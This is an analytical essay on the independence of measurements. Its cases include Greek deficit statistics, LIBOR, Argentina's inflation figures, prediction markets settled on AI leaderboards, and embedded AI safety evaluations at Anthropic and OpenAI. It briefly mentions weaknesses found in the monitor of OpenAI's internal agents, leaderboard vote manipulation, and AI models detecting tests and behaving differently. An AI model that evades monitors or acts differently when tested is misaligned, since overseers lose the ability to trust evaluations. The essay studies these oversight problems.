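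That judgment let him ask for a new hearing but did not clear him. That August, the International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) noted that the Greek Supreme Court had agreed to reopen the case. A deputy prosecutor then told the Supreme Court that the court that convicted Georgiou had misread the European code. In September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had annulled the conviction. The ruling also ended the prosecution, according to bankingnews.gr. Georgiou had sent the figures almost 16 years earlier and had lived under a final conviction for eight years.

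Although Georgiou himself fared worse, the European Union has supported both his figures and the methods behind them, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021). Xafa writes that Greece still uses the same methodology.

### Which protections held

| | Britain's early access | US jobs figures | Greek deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the head | Not tested | None against dismissal | Failed in the Greek courts until 2026 |
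| Career staff | The head of the office ended the practice | Kept publishing bad news, but many left | Some faced prosecution too |
| Published rules and methods | The limit on numbers did little | No known interference | Still in use |
| Outside validation | The Statistics Authority backed the ban | Advisory boards gone, tax records remain | Eurostat accepted the figures |
| Private data | Showed that the early movement was specific to official figures | Also pointed to weak hiring | Little to compare |

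Figures were safest where someone outside the government's control could check them. A Greek minister who wanted to report a smaller deficit after 2010 would have had to get the figure past Eurostat, and an American president who wanted to report more jobs would have to explain why the count didn't match the tax records. The people who produced the figures had much weaker protection, and in the United States almost no rules protected them.

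This weakness could still affect later figures, because the next head of the office knows what happened to the last one. In the earlier condition, shading paid when the favour B exceeded the expected penalty, p × L. An official whom the government can punish for an honest result also has to count the expected cost of honesty, C, so shading pays when

B + C > p × L.

Suppose nobody offers the official anything, so B is zero. If she gives an honest verdict, she has a 20% chance of being dismissed, which would cost her $500,000, so C is $100,000. If she shades the verdict, she has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost her $1 million, so the expected penalty is $50,000. She does better by shading. If the law cut the chance of dismissal to 5%, C would fall to $25,000 and she would do better by being honest.

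These cases may also make statistical offices look more resistant to political pressure than they are. Georgiou and McEntarfer became famous because their offices published figures that politicians disliked. An office that quietly gives in attracts less attention, unless outsiders can measure the same thing, as private economists did when Argentina understated its inflation.

### Government AI institutes have fewer outside checks

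The American AI centre, whose head has no special legal protection, lost two directors in 2026 and has stopped publishing its safety reports. It is unclear whether the changes of director caused this. The halt drew far less attention than one missing month of the unemployment rate, which people noticed because the labour bureau publishes it every month. An AI institute could get the same protection by announcing its release dates in advance, so that people would notice a missing report.

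Long-serving staff would help an AI institute less than they helped the labour bureau. The bureau has used similar surveys for decades, so an odd change of method would stand out. AI evaluators have to revise their tests for almost every new generation of models, so a director who wanted a milder result could order a revision that looked routine.

No international body checks governments' AI evaluations the way Eurostat checks EU members' deficit figures. Foreign institutes could repeat some American tests, but only while the developers and the White House allow them access to the models. Private evaluators could also do some of this checking if the institutes published their methods.

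Some tests of hacking or weapons knowledge have to stay classified, so private evaluators can't compare their results with the official ones. The institute could still publish the model's name, the date it finished testing and a digital fingerprint of the report, so that nobody could later rewrite the report without detection or deny that it existed. Inspectors with security clearance who answer to the legislature rather than to ministers could rerun a sample of the tests. This wouldn't be as good as Eurostat's public acceptance of Greece's accounts, because the public would have to trust the inspectors.

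An institute could easily copy the British reform on early access. A bad verdict on a model could move a listed developer's share price, so the institute should publish a short list of the people who see verdicts in advance. It probably couldn't check for leaks with Kurov and colleagues' method, which needs dozens of comparable releases, because it may publish only a few verdicts a year.

### Comparing public and private bias

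No one knows whether government institutes are more or less biased than private evaluators. Their published reports can't settle the question because they mostly cover different tests. To find out, researchers would need both kinds of evaluator to score the same models on the same tasks, and a separate team to score the models again without knowing who had made or evaluated them.

They would then compare each evaluator's errors when its funder had a stake in the result with its errors when the funder had none. Suppose a public institute overscores models by 6 points when its government plans to buy them and by 1 point otherwise. The government's interest would account for 5 points. If a private evaluator overscored models by 12 points when their developers paid it and by 2 points otherwise, the fee would account for 10. The subtraction removes any general leniency, which might only reflect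 an evaluator's choice of method.

If scores typically varied by 10 points from test to test for unrelated reasons, distinguishing 5 points from 10 would take about 125 tests of each of the four kinds, or roughly 500 in total. Detecting a one-point difference would take more than 12,000 in total. The researchers would also need to see the reports that an institute or a developer chose not to publish, because withholding an evaluator's most distorted results, or its most honest ones, could make it look unbiased.

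A change in the law could provide evidence sooner. If a country protected the head of its AI institute from dismissal, researchers could compare the institute's verdicts with those of private evaluators on the same models before and after the change. If the institute became harsher only on models its government had a stake in, the head's fear of dismissal would be the most likely reason for the earlier leniency.

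## What protects a measurement that triggers a payment?

Once a published score settles a contract, anyone who buys the contract has a reason to manipulate the score, and the maintainer may never find out who they are. A government that wants a better figure is easier to identify. Rules on fees, company shares and job offers don't cover an outsider who holds 1,000 "yes" shares in the contract.

When a payment depends on which model scores highest, a small error can decide who gets the money. Suppose company A's model leads company B's by 3 points, and each has about 7,500 votes, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points. There is still roughly a 30% chance that B's model is better, but a contract on the top score pays everything to A's backers. Someone who can shift the result by 4 points can therefore send the whole payment to B's backers instead. Someone who learns the score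 early can profit without changing it, so even an accurate score may have been used to cheat other traders.

### Betting on the top Arena model

Polymarket traders could bet on which company would own the model with the highest Arena score on October 31, 2025. According to the rules reproduced on Polymarket Explorer, a site that tracks the platform's trades, the market would settle based on the leaderboard at noon Eastern time, with "style control" on, which is Arena's default. Style control adjusts the scores for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes regardless of an answer's content. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically would win, so Google would beat xAI.

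If the leaderboard was offline at noon, Polymarket would use the first reading after it came back. If it never came back, Polymarket would use "another resolution source", which the rules did not name. Traders could therefore have been paid based on a different measurement from the one they had bet on.

The details of a contract's rules can change who wins. A contract for April 17, 2026, listed in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*, used Arena scores with style control off and ranked individual models instead of companies. If two versions of Claude tied, the one with the shorter name would win. A trader who had read only the question might not know which of Arena's rankings decided the payment.

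The rules for a contract on the end of 2026, also on Polymarket Explorer, pick the winner by Arena rank, breaking ties by unrounded score and then alphabetical order. This probably gives the same result as using the score alone, because Arena has usually given models the same rank when it can't distinguish them statistically. The model with the highest score therefore always shares first place and wins the tiebreak, so a fraction of a point can still decide the contract.

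The sums are small so far. In the October contract, 884 people traded $75,000 on one company's chances, and the April contract drew $67,000 across all its outcomes. Two contracts on whether the next Claude Mythos model would debut on Arena at 1,520 or 1,540 points drew $117,000 and $189,000. For comparison, Polymarket and its rival Kalshi together handled about $24 billion of trading in April 2026.

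Contracts on debut scores use a particularly poor measurement. Private testing can raise a launch score by 10 or 20 points through luck alone, and the developer has seen the test results before anyone places a bet. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* describes a contract with a similar weakness. It pays if any model reaches the named score at any moment before the deadline, so a lucky early reading is enough even if later votes lower the score.

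Nobody has publicly documented a case of someone rigging Arena to win a bet, but it may be possible. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking in a simulated Arena without bot protection or other defences. The small sums at stake probably provide some protection, but would no longer do so if these markets grew.

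### Insiders and disputed settlements

Trading on inside information has led to a criminal case. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, saying he had used confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Fortune (2026). The alleged bets were on what people were searching for, not on a leaderboard. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports that he was charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and did not enter a plea at his first appearance.

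According to Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, the same account had reportedly made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model. Dubach also describes software that found accounts "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates. This is much weaker evidence, because if 1,000 accounts each made seven 50/50 bets, about eight would win all seven by luck.

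Arena's staff and a developer's testing team could have an advantage in betting on a model's debut score if they see it before publication. Banning them from betting would help, and so would letting fewer people see the score early. When British ministers and officials lost early access to economic figures, the suspicious trading before publication almost vanished.

Settlements can also go wrong after the event. Holders of the crypto token UMA vote on disputed Polymarket outcomes, and they may have bet on those outcomes themselves. In March 2025 a $7 million market paid out as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, which it had not yet done. Users accused a large token holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket conceded that the result went against users' expectations but refused to give refunds.

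### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

A much larger contract once depended on a judgement about AI. Microsoft had rights to a share of OpenAI's revenue and to use its technology, but some of these rights would end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to determine when contractual rights end. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a 2024 report that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

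On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but would spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service also depended on AGI, but its basic licence for models and products would run through 2032 either way.

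The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI took in $30 billion a year, a one-year delay in the verdict could be worth up to $6 billion to Microsoft. The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone, since OpenAI would gain from an early declaration. But the announcement did not cover who would choose or pay the experts, what evidence they would see, or whether they could hold shares in either company. It would have been difficult to find AI experts with no stake in Microsoft or OpenAI.

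OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI condition from their payment terms. Under an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, also concluded that the condition was gone. A fixed date and a cap are much harder to dispute than a definition of intelligence, and neither company now gains money by influencing a panel.

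### How banks bent LIBOR

LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, helped set the interest on at least $300 trillion of loans and other contracts. Every working day, a panel of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. For dollar rates, the calculation typically dropped the four highest and four lowest of 16 estimates and averaged the rest. A bank could submit a rate without having borrowed at it.

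The banks' own traders held contracts whose payouts depended on LIBOR, and they asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to nudge the numbers up or down. British regulators counted at least 257 such requests by Barclays traders between 2005 and 2009, for LIBOR and a similar European rate. During the financial crisis, banks also submitted low estimates because high ones would have made it look as if other banks didn't trust them. Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million in penalties in June 2012, and other banks later paid more.

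Dropping the extreme estimates limited the damage one bank could do but did not prevent it. Suppose the 16 estimates run from 3.01% to 3.16% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The middle eight average 3.085%. If the bank that estimated 3.05% submits 3.20% instead, 0.15 points higher, the average rises by only 0.01 points, to 3.095%. On $100 billion of three-month contracts, that increase is still worth $2.5 million.

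It was also hard to prove that an estimate was dishonest, because several answers could be reasonable on the same morning. In July 2025 Britain's Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two former traders because the trial judges had misdirected the juries on whether a submission influenced by a bank's trading interests could be genuine. Prosecutors would face much the same difficulty with AI evaluators who choose between defensible scoring rules.

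### From estimates to transactions

In July 2013 IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They make a benchmark's administrator responsible for the whole process, including work it gives to others. The administrator should control its conflicts of interest, publish its method, consult users before important changes, and plan for what happens if the benchmark ends. It should also investigate complaints, keep records for five years and submit to audits. People who supply estimates should follow a code of conduct.

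Under the principles, benchmarks should also be based on real transactions in an active market. LIBOR could not easily meet this condition. In 2018 a committee convened by the Federal Reserve put typical three-month borrowing by large banks at about $500 million a day, which was tiny compared with the value of the contracts that depended on LIBOR. Regulators therefore moved dollar contracts towards SOFR, a rate based on overnight loans secured by US government bonds. The New York Fed calculates SOFR from well over $1 trillion of daily trades. The last dollar LIBOR panel closed in June 2023.

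To move SOFR, someone has to borrow or lend a lot of money on bad terms, whereas a trader could move LIBOR by emailing a colleague. This is a strong argument for basing benchmarks on transactions, but the effect of that change hasn't been tested separately, because regulators were also fining banks and tightening supervision. SOFR also measures something different from LIBOR, since a secured overnight loan carries much less risk than an unsecured three-month one.

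Arena votes, like transactions, record what people chose rather than a developer's estimate of what they would choose. But voters give up almost nothing to vote, so real choices protect Arena less than real trades protect SOFR.

### Argentina's inflation figures and growth warrants

In early 2007 Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and outside economists soon stopped believing the figures. In a 2013 paper, the economist Alberto Cavallo checked them against prices from the website of the country's largest supermarket between October 2007 and March 2011. He did the same for Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where his online indexes roughly matched official inflation. In Argentina, online inflation was nearly three times the official rate. The match in the other four countries makes it unlikely that his method simply exaggerated inflation.

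The government had issued bonds whose principal rose with the official index. If prices rose 20% but the index rose 8%, a bond of 1,000 pesos grew to 1,080 pesos instead of 1,200, and its owner lost 120 pesos in a year. The government controlled the index that determined how much it owed. In 2011 it also fined consultancies that published higher inflation estimates, so people who could check the figure had a reason to keep quiet.

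An understatement of inflation that saved the government money on the bonds could cost it money on another contract. After its default, Argentina had given creditors warrants that paid extra if the economy grew fast enough after adjusting for inflation. If the value of output rose 25% and prices rose 22%, real growth would be about 2.5%. If statisticians put the price rise at only 15%, they would report growth of almost 9%, which could trigger a payment on the warrants.

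In 2014 Argentina's statistical office switched from measuring output in 1993 prices to measuring it in 2004 prices. It then put growth in 2013 at about 3%, just below the roughly 3.2% that would trigger a payment, and Argentina paid nothing. Investors who held the euro warrants sued in London. In April 2023 the High Court ruled for them and put the amount due at about €1.3 billion plus interest. The Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in 2024.

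The case depended on how the contract adjusted its thresholds when the base year changed, so the investors could win without proving that anyone had falsified growth figures. Updating a base year is normal and often improves the figures. Contracts on AI benchmarks face the same difficulty. When Epoch corrected FrontierMath's faulty problems, every model's score rose, so a bet that some model would pass 80% could have paid out because of the corrections. A contract should specify one version of the benchmark or explain in advance how to convert scores between versions.

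### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on settlement design. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute round at or above its opening price. Until August, the contract settled on a single reading of a price that combined data from many exchanges. A trader who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push that reading across the opening price.

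After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance, a large exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of a round, compared with the rest of the round and with the months before any such contract existed. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in rounds that were still close to even as in the others. In those close rounds, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news should have had a more lasting effect.

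Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of rounds with the most unusual burst of trading at the end, about 1,600 rounds. When the burst went against a side that traders had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal rounds. Hedging by market makers doesn't easily explain this, because someone who has sold a nearly decided contract has little risk left to hedge.

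The study identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators and calculated that they made $8.2 million in the suspicious rounds over two months, mostly from retail traders. This is weaker evidence than the trading pattern because the researchers chose accounts that had made at least $2,000 in those rounds. Some may have just been lucky, and lucky accounts would also look skilled in the suspicious rounds and ordinary in the rest.

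A longer contract seemed safer. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same price source, but trading in its last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin has more time to move so far from its opening price that a late push can't change the winner.

### Why an average is harder to move

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling these contracts on average prices, and from August 14 the five-minute contract used a 60-second average. Suppose Bitcoin stays $40 below the opening price for the first 50 seconds of the final minute. A trader with 10,000 "up" shares, bought at 20 cents each, will lose $2,000 if nothing changes and gain $8,000 if the contract settles "up". He then buys 20 bitcoins and pushes the price up by $60.

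If the price is read once, at the end, it is $20 above the opening price and he wins. If it is averaged over 60 seconds, the extra $60 lasts only a sixth of the minute and raises the average by $10. That leaves the average $30 below the opening price, so he loses.

To raise the average by $60 in the same ten seconds, he would have to push the price up by $360. If the price rises in proportion to what he buys, he needs 120 bitcoins instead of 20. If the price later returns to normal, he has overpaid by an average of $180 each on 120 bitcoins, or $21,600, compared with $30 each on 20 bitcoins, or $600. The push is six times as large but costs 36 times as much, which is more than he can win. He could instead make a smaller push last the whole minute, but other traders would have longer to sell to him.

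The results at Polymarket fit this reasoning. In the 79 days before the switch, the extra trading at the end of close rounds was about 3.3 times that in other rounds. In the 79 days from August 14, Dai and colleagues detected no difference. They also found little sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the whole minute.

Other findings about the switch need more caution. The 921 accounts that met the study's definition of manipulators in the earlier period made $7.4 million in suspicious rounds before the switch and $8,000 after it. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers had selected accounts with good past results. Late bursts would also have decided fewer rounds under an average, even if the traders had not meant to manipulate anything. The change in trading behaviour is harder to attribute to these causes. But press coverage of the study in July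 may have deterred some manipulators, and the longer contracts can't serve as a comparison group because they switched to averages too.

Averaging also doesn't protect a measurement from participants who are large enough to move the average or who work together. Currency traders at several banks colluded to move an exchange-rate benchmark that used a one-minute window, and regulators fined six banks about $4.3 billion in November 2014. The administrator widened the window to five minutes in February 2015.

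Averaging would help less on Arena, whose score already combines votes collected over time. Suppose A scores 1,500 for six days and falls to 1,496 on the seventh, when Arena removes suspect votes, while B stays at 1,497. A's average for the week is about 1,499.4, so A would still win. If the removed votes were fake, the average would preserve their effect. A better rule would use the votes cast by the deadline but recalculate the score a week later, after Arena had finished removing the fakes.

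### Which protections have evidence behind them

| Protection | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average over a window | Extra late trading in close Bitcoin rounds disappeared | One switch, no comparison group |
| Longer contract | Far less late trading in the fifteen-minute contract | The two contracts may attract different traders |
| No early access | Early price movements almost vanished in Britain | Nobody traced a leak |
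| Independent measurement | Online prices exposed Argentina's inflation figures | Exposure did not stop the understatement |
| Real transactions instead of estimates | LIBOR was easy to bend with an estimate | Many other rules changed at once |
| Clear rule for changes of method | Argentina's investors won in court | The judgment came more than eight years after the missed payment |

The evidence is strongest for measures that make a result harder to influence or to learn before it is published. The IOSCO principles are sensible, but nobody has shown how much bias the records, codes of conduct and audits they call for prevent by themselves. The cheapest principles for a small maintainer to adopt would be publishing its method and announcing changes before they take effect.

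Dai and colleagues also mention limiting how much one trader can bet, which would reduce the gain from manipulation. A gradual payout would reduce it too. If a share paid nothing when A trailed B by 20 points, $1 when A led by 20, and a proportionate amount in between, a 4-point change would move the payment by 10 cents instead of a dollar. A trader with 1,000 shares would gain $100 from it instead of $1,000. Both ideas make sense, but neither has been through a test like Polymarket's switch to averages.

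Bans on betting by insiders are also good practice, though for now they are hard to enforce. The Google case suggests that investigators can sometimes identify the person behind an account. But Polymarket's international platform has let people trade through crypto wallets without verifying their identity, and a maintainer can't easily tell whether one of those wallets belongs to an employee's friend.

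## Can an evaluator be independent when the developer controls access?

Outsiders can see an AI developer's records of how it trains and monitors its models only if the company agrees. Researchers could study how traders pushed Bitcoin's price without such permission because exchanges publish their trades.

Financial auditors are in a stronger position. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, an auditor has the right to see a company's books at any time and to require its staff to explain them, and anyone who knowingly misleads the auditor commits a crime. If the company still withholds important evidence, the auditor can refuse to give an opinion on the accounts, which is likely to alarm lenders and shareholders.

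Most AI evaluators need an invitation from the developer to test a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company as "inviting external experts" to test its models. In Britain and America, the developer can usually release the model even if an evaluator refuses to give a verdict.

### How limited access can mislead readers

Control over access can influence an evaluator much as a fee does, because the developer can choose not to invite the evaluator back. It can also make an honest evaluator's report misleading.

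Restricted access can make a clean report less informative even if the evaluator takes no money from the developer. Suppose one developer in five has a serious safety problem, and an evaluator with full access would find 90% of such problems. A clean report would then cut the chance of a problem from 20% to about 2%. An evaluator who could examine only half of the developer's systems might find 45%, and a clean report would leave the chance at about 12%. If the developer knew where the problem was and kept the evaluator away from it, the chance would still be 20% after a clean report.

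Much of the evidence in ordinary pre-release tests comes from the developer. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can more easily survive a dispute with it. If Anthropic stopped inviting METR, METR would lose data but could still pay its staff. In May 2026, METR wrote that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence from outside the report. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and an evaluator that a developer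 stops inviting has no later reports to compare.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff between August 12 and October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, staffing and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

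METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic did not need METR's consent to redact material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, but found some hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

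Anthropic doesn't seem to have used this power to hide an unwelcome verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement, although readers can't judge how well the hidden evidence supports either side.

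Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. This is a more serious limit than a redaction, because METR knows what the redacted evidence contained but never learned what the cancelled check would have shown.

Bak-Coleman reported that an evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. Bot Mutiny adds that the evaluator received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without the same conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

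British MPs have tried to see the missing evidence. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), told a Commons committee that the company would not provide the unredacted report because the material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a committee could read the material in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Anthropic might reasonably worry about a leak, but confidential disclosure would largely address its stated concern about what rivals could learn. In America, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

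### The terms of OpenAI's four pilots

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists common protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe each group's terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms for Goodfire and METR.

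| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Approval of staff | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Scope | Six people for four months, on training, evaluations and internal use | Monitoring and debugging training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | One large training run, with a second assessment of monitoring planned | Six weeks on selected alignment tests |
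| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Common protocol | Common protocol | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Internal-only models | Access to selected unreleased models | Work on models in training | Access to saved versions from the chosen run | Access to at least one, but no publication of results |
| Escalation | Common protocol | Common protocol | Common protocol | OpenAI executives and a board committee |
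| Conflicts and cooling-off | Common protocol | Common protocol | Common protocol | Common protocol, plus screening by OpenAI |

OpenAI's screening of Transluce's staff could catch an evaluator with a stake in a rival. It could also let OpenAI turn away someone it expects to be difficult. Transluce would be better protected if OpenAI had to explain each refusal and Transluce could publish the number of refusals.

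*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a cooling-off period to protect a developer's intellectual property, presumably by stopping evaluators from taking its secrets straight to a competitor. That would not stop an evaluator from writing a favorable report in the hope of a job at the developer, so a cooling-off period meant to protect independence has to cover jobs there.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo has no logs that show it, Apollo can report the refusal and how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

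Transluce may study an internal-only model but can publish results only about released models. It will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may be independent of OpenAI's managers, but the public would still have to trust part of OpenAI's governance to act on anything Transluce can't publish.

Goodfire's work is hard to call an independent assessment because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the prospect of such a sale could influence a company's owners far more than any evaluation fee.

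### Why evaluators accept these terms

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to the pilots' narrow scope. She said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule would probably discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem discreetly.

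OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but argued that they did not fulfill Altman's promise. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

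Evaluators argue for accepting access on the developer's terms because testing a nearly finished model from outside misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught problems like the one behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model may already be dangerous while only the developer's staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on how the company monitors the model.

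Earlier embedded assessments were also smaller. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR's first assessment at Anthropic involved one person for three weeks. METR and Redwood later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

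I think an evaluator can reasonably accept a limited pilot if it can explain the limits and leave when they become too tight. The risk is that OpenAI gets credit for outside scrutiny immediately, while broader access is only an intention. If the 2027 assessment has the same restrictions, calling it a pilot will be a weak justification for them.

### Giving evaluators more control

Giving evaluators the right to report limits on their access is the easiest remedy to adopt, and Apollo and Transluce already have versions of it. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is much more useful than a general warning that access was incomplete. But the disclosure experiments give little reason to expect readers to adjust correctly, and disclosure doesn't supply the missing evidence.

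*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. Developers could refuse further requests only for a specific reason, which they would have to share with the evaluator. Because AI capabilities are advancing quickly, the paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

A legal right of entry would go further, because the developer could not end an assessment by withdrawing its invitation. The paper cites onsite inspections of banks, nuclear plants, meat producers and drug factories. In most of these fields, inspectors act for a public authority. A legislature could give private AI evaluators similar powers, but it would first have to decide who qualified, how they would protect secrets and who could discipline them. Such powers would answer SE Gyges's objection that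 Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

The paper proposes that developers keep a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator retains editorial control. If they disagree about what counts as sensitive, an outside referee with no stake in the developer or its rivals could decide, much as judges can examine trade secrets in private. Suppose METR wanted to publish that a measure had risen from 10 to 20 in six months, and Anthropic said the exact figures would help competitors. The referee might let METR write that the measure had "roughly doubled". A right to appeal to a referee would have helped in the Anthropic assessment, though some secrets might have been too sensitive to publish even in approximate form.

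For findings that a company ignores, the paper recommends making a senior employee responsible for the response and sending serious disputes to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepted and report its progress. If that failed, the evaluator would take particularly serious concerns to a government body. Escalation works only if the recipient can act on the problem. A board can dismiss executives but may want to protect the company, while a regulator needs legal powers and some independence from ministers.

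### How often companies respond to findings

Better access matters less if companies ignore what evaluators find. The Belfer Center study began with 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, drawn from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, which were set in advance.

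The researchers then looked for a response that the company had publicly credited to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Only 25 of the 179 findings had a specific and proportionate response of this kind. Governments also responded to few of the findings. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

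The other 154 include any problem that a company fixed without crediting the evaluator. The company might have found the problem itself, or kept quiet about the fix to avoid helping attackers. If companies had quietly fixed half of those 154 problems, the share they had neglected would be 43% instead of 86%. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

A documented fix may not work. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affect the system in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. If evaluators had a right to repeat their tests after a fix, the results would be better evidence than a company's announcement.

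The findings also came from evaluators with very different access, so the overall figure doesn't show whether evaluators get better results by working inside a company. Stephen Casper worked on both the Belfer study and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so a check of the classifications by other researchers would be particularly useful.

### Wrong verdicts that nothing exposes

Many of the studies of credit ratings and audits used later defaults or corrected accounts to identify wrong verdicts. If an AI evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model, there may never be a similar event that reveals the mistake.

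Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at 1%, when it is really 5%. If ten similar models are deployed, the chance that none causes a catastrophe is about 90% using the evaluator's estimate and 60% using the true figure. Ten uneventful releases would therefore do little to show that the estimate was wrong. An accident might not show this either, because the developer could have changed the model's safeguards since the evaluation.

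Unlike a bond, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Investors who lose money on a bond can sue the people who misled them, but the victims of an AI accident may have no contract with the developer or the evaluator. The research on ratings and audits is still a good guide to how fees and job offers affect people, but a weaker guide to whether a bad AI evaluator will eventually face lawsuits or lose its reputation.

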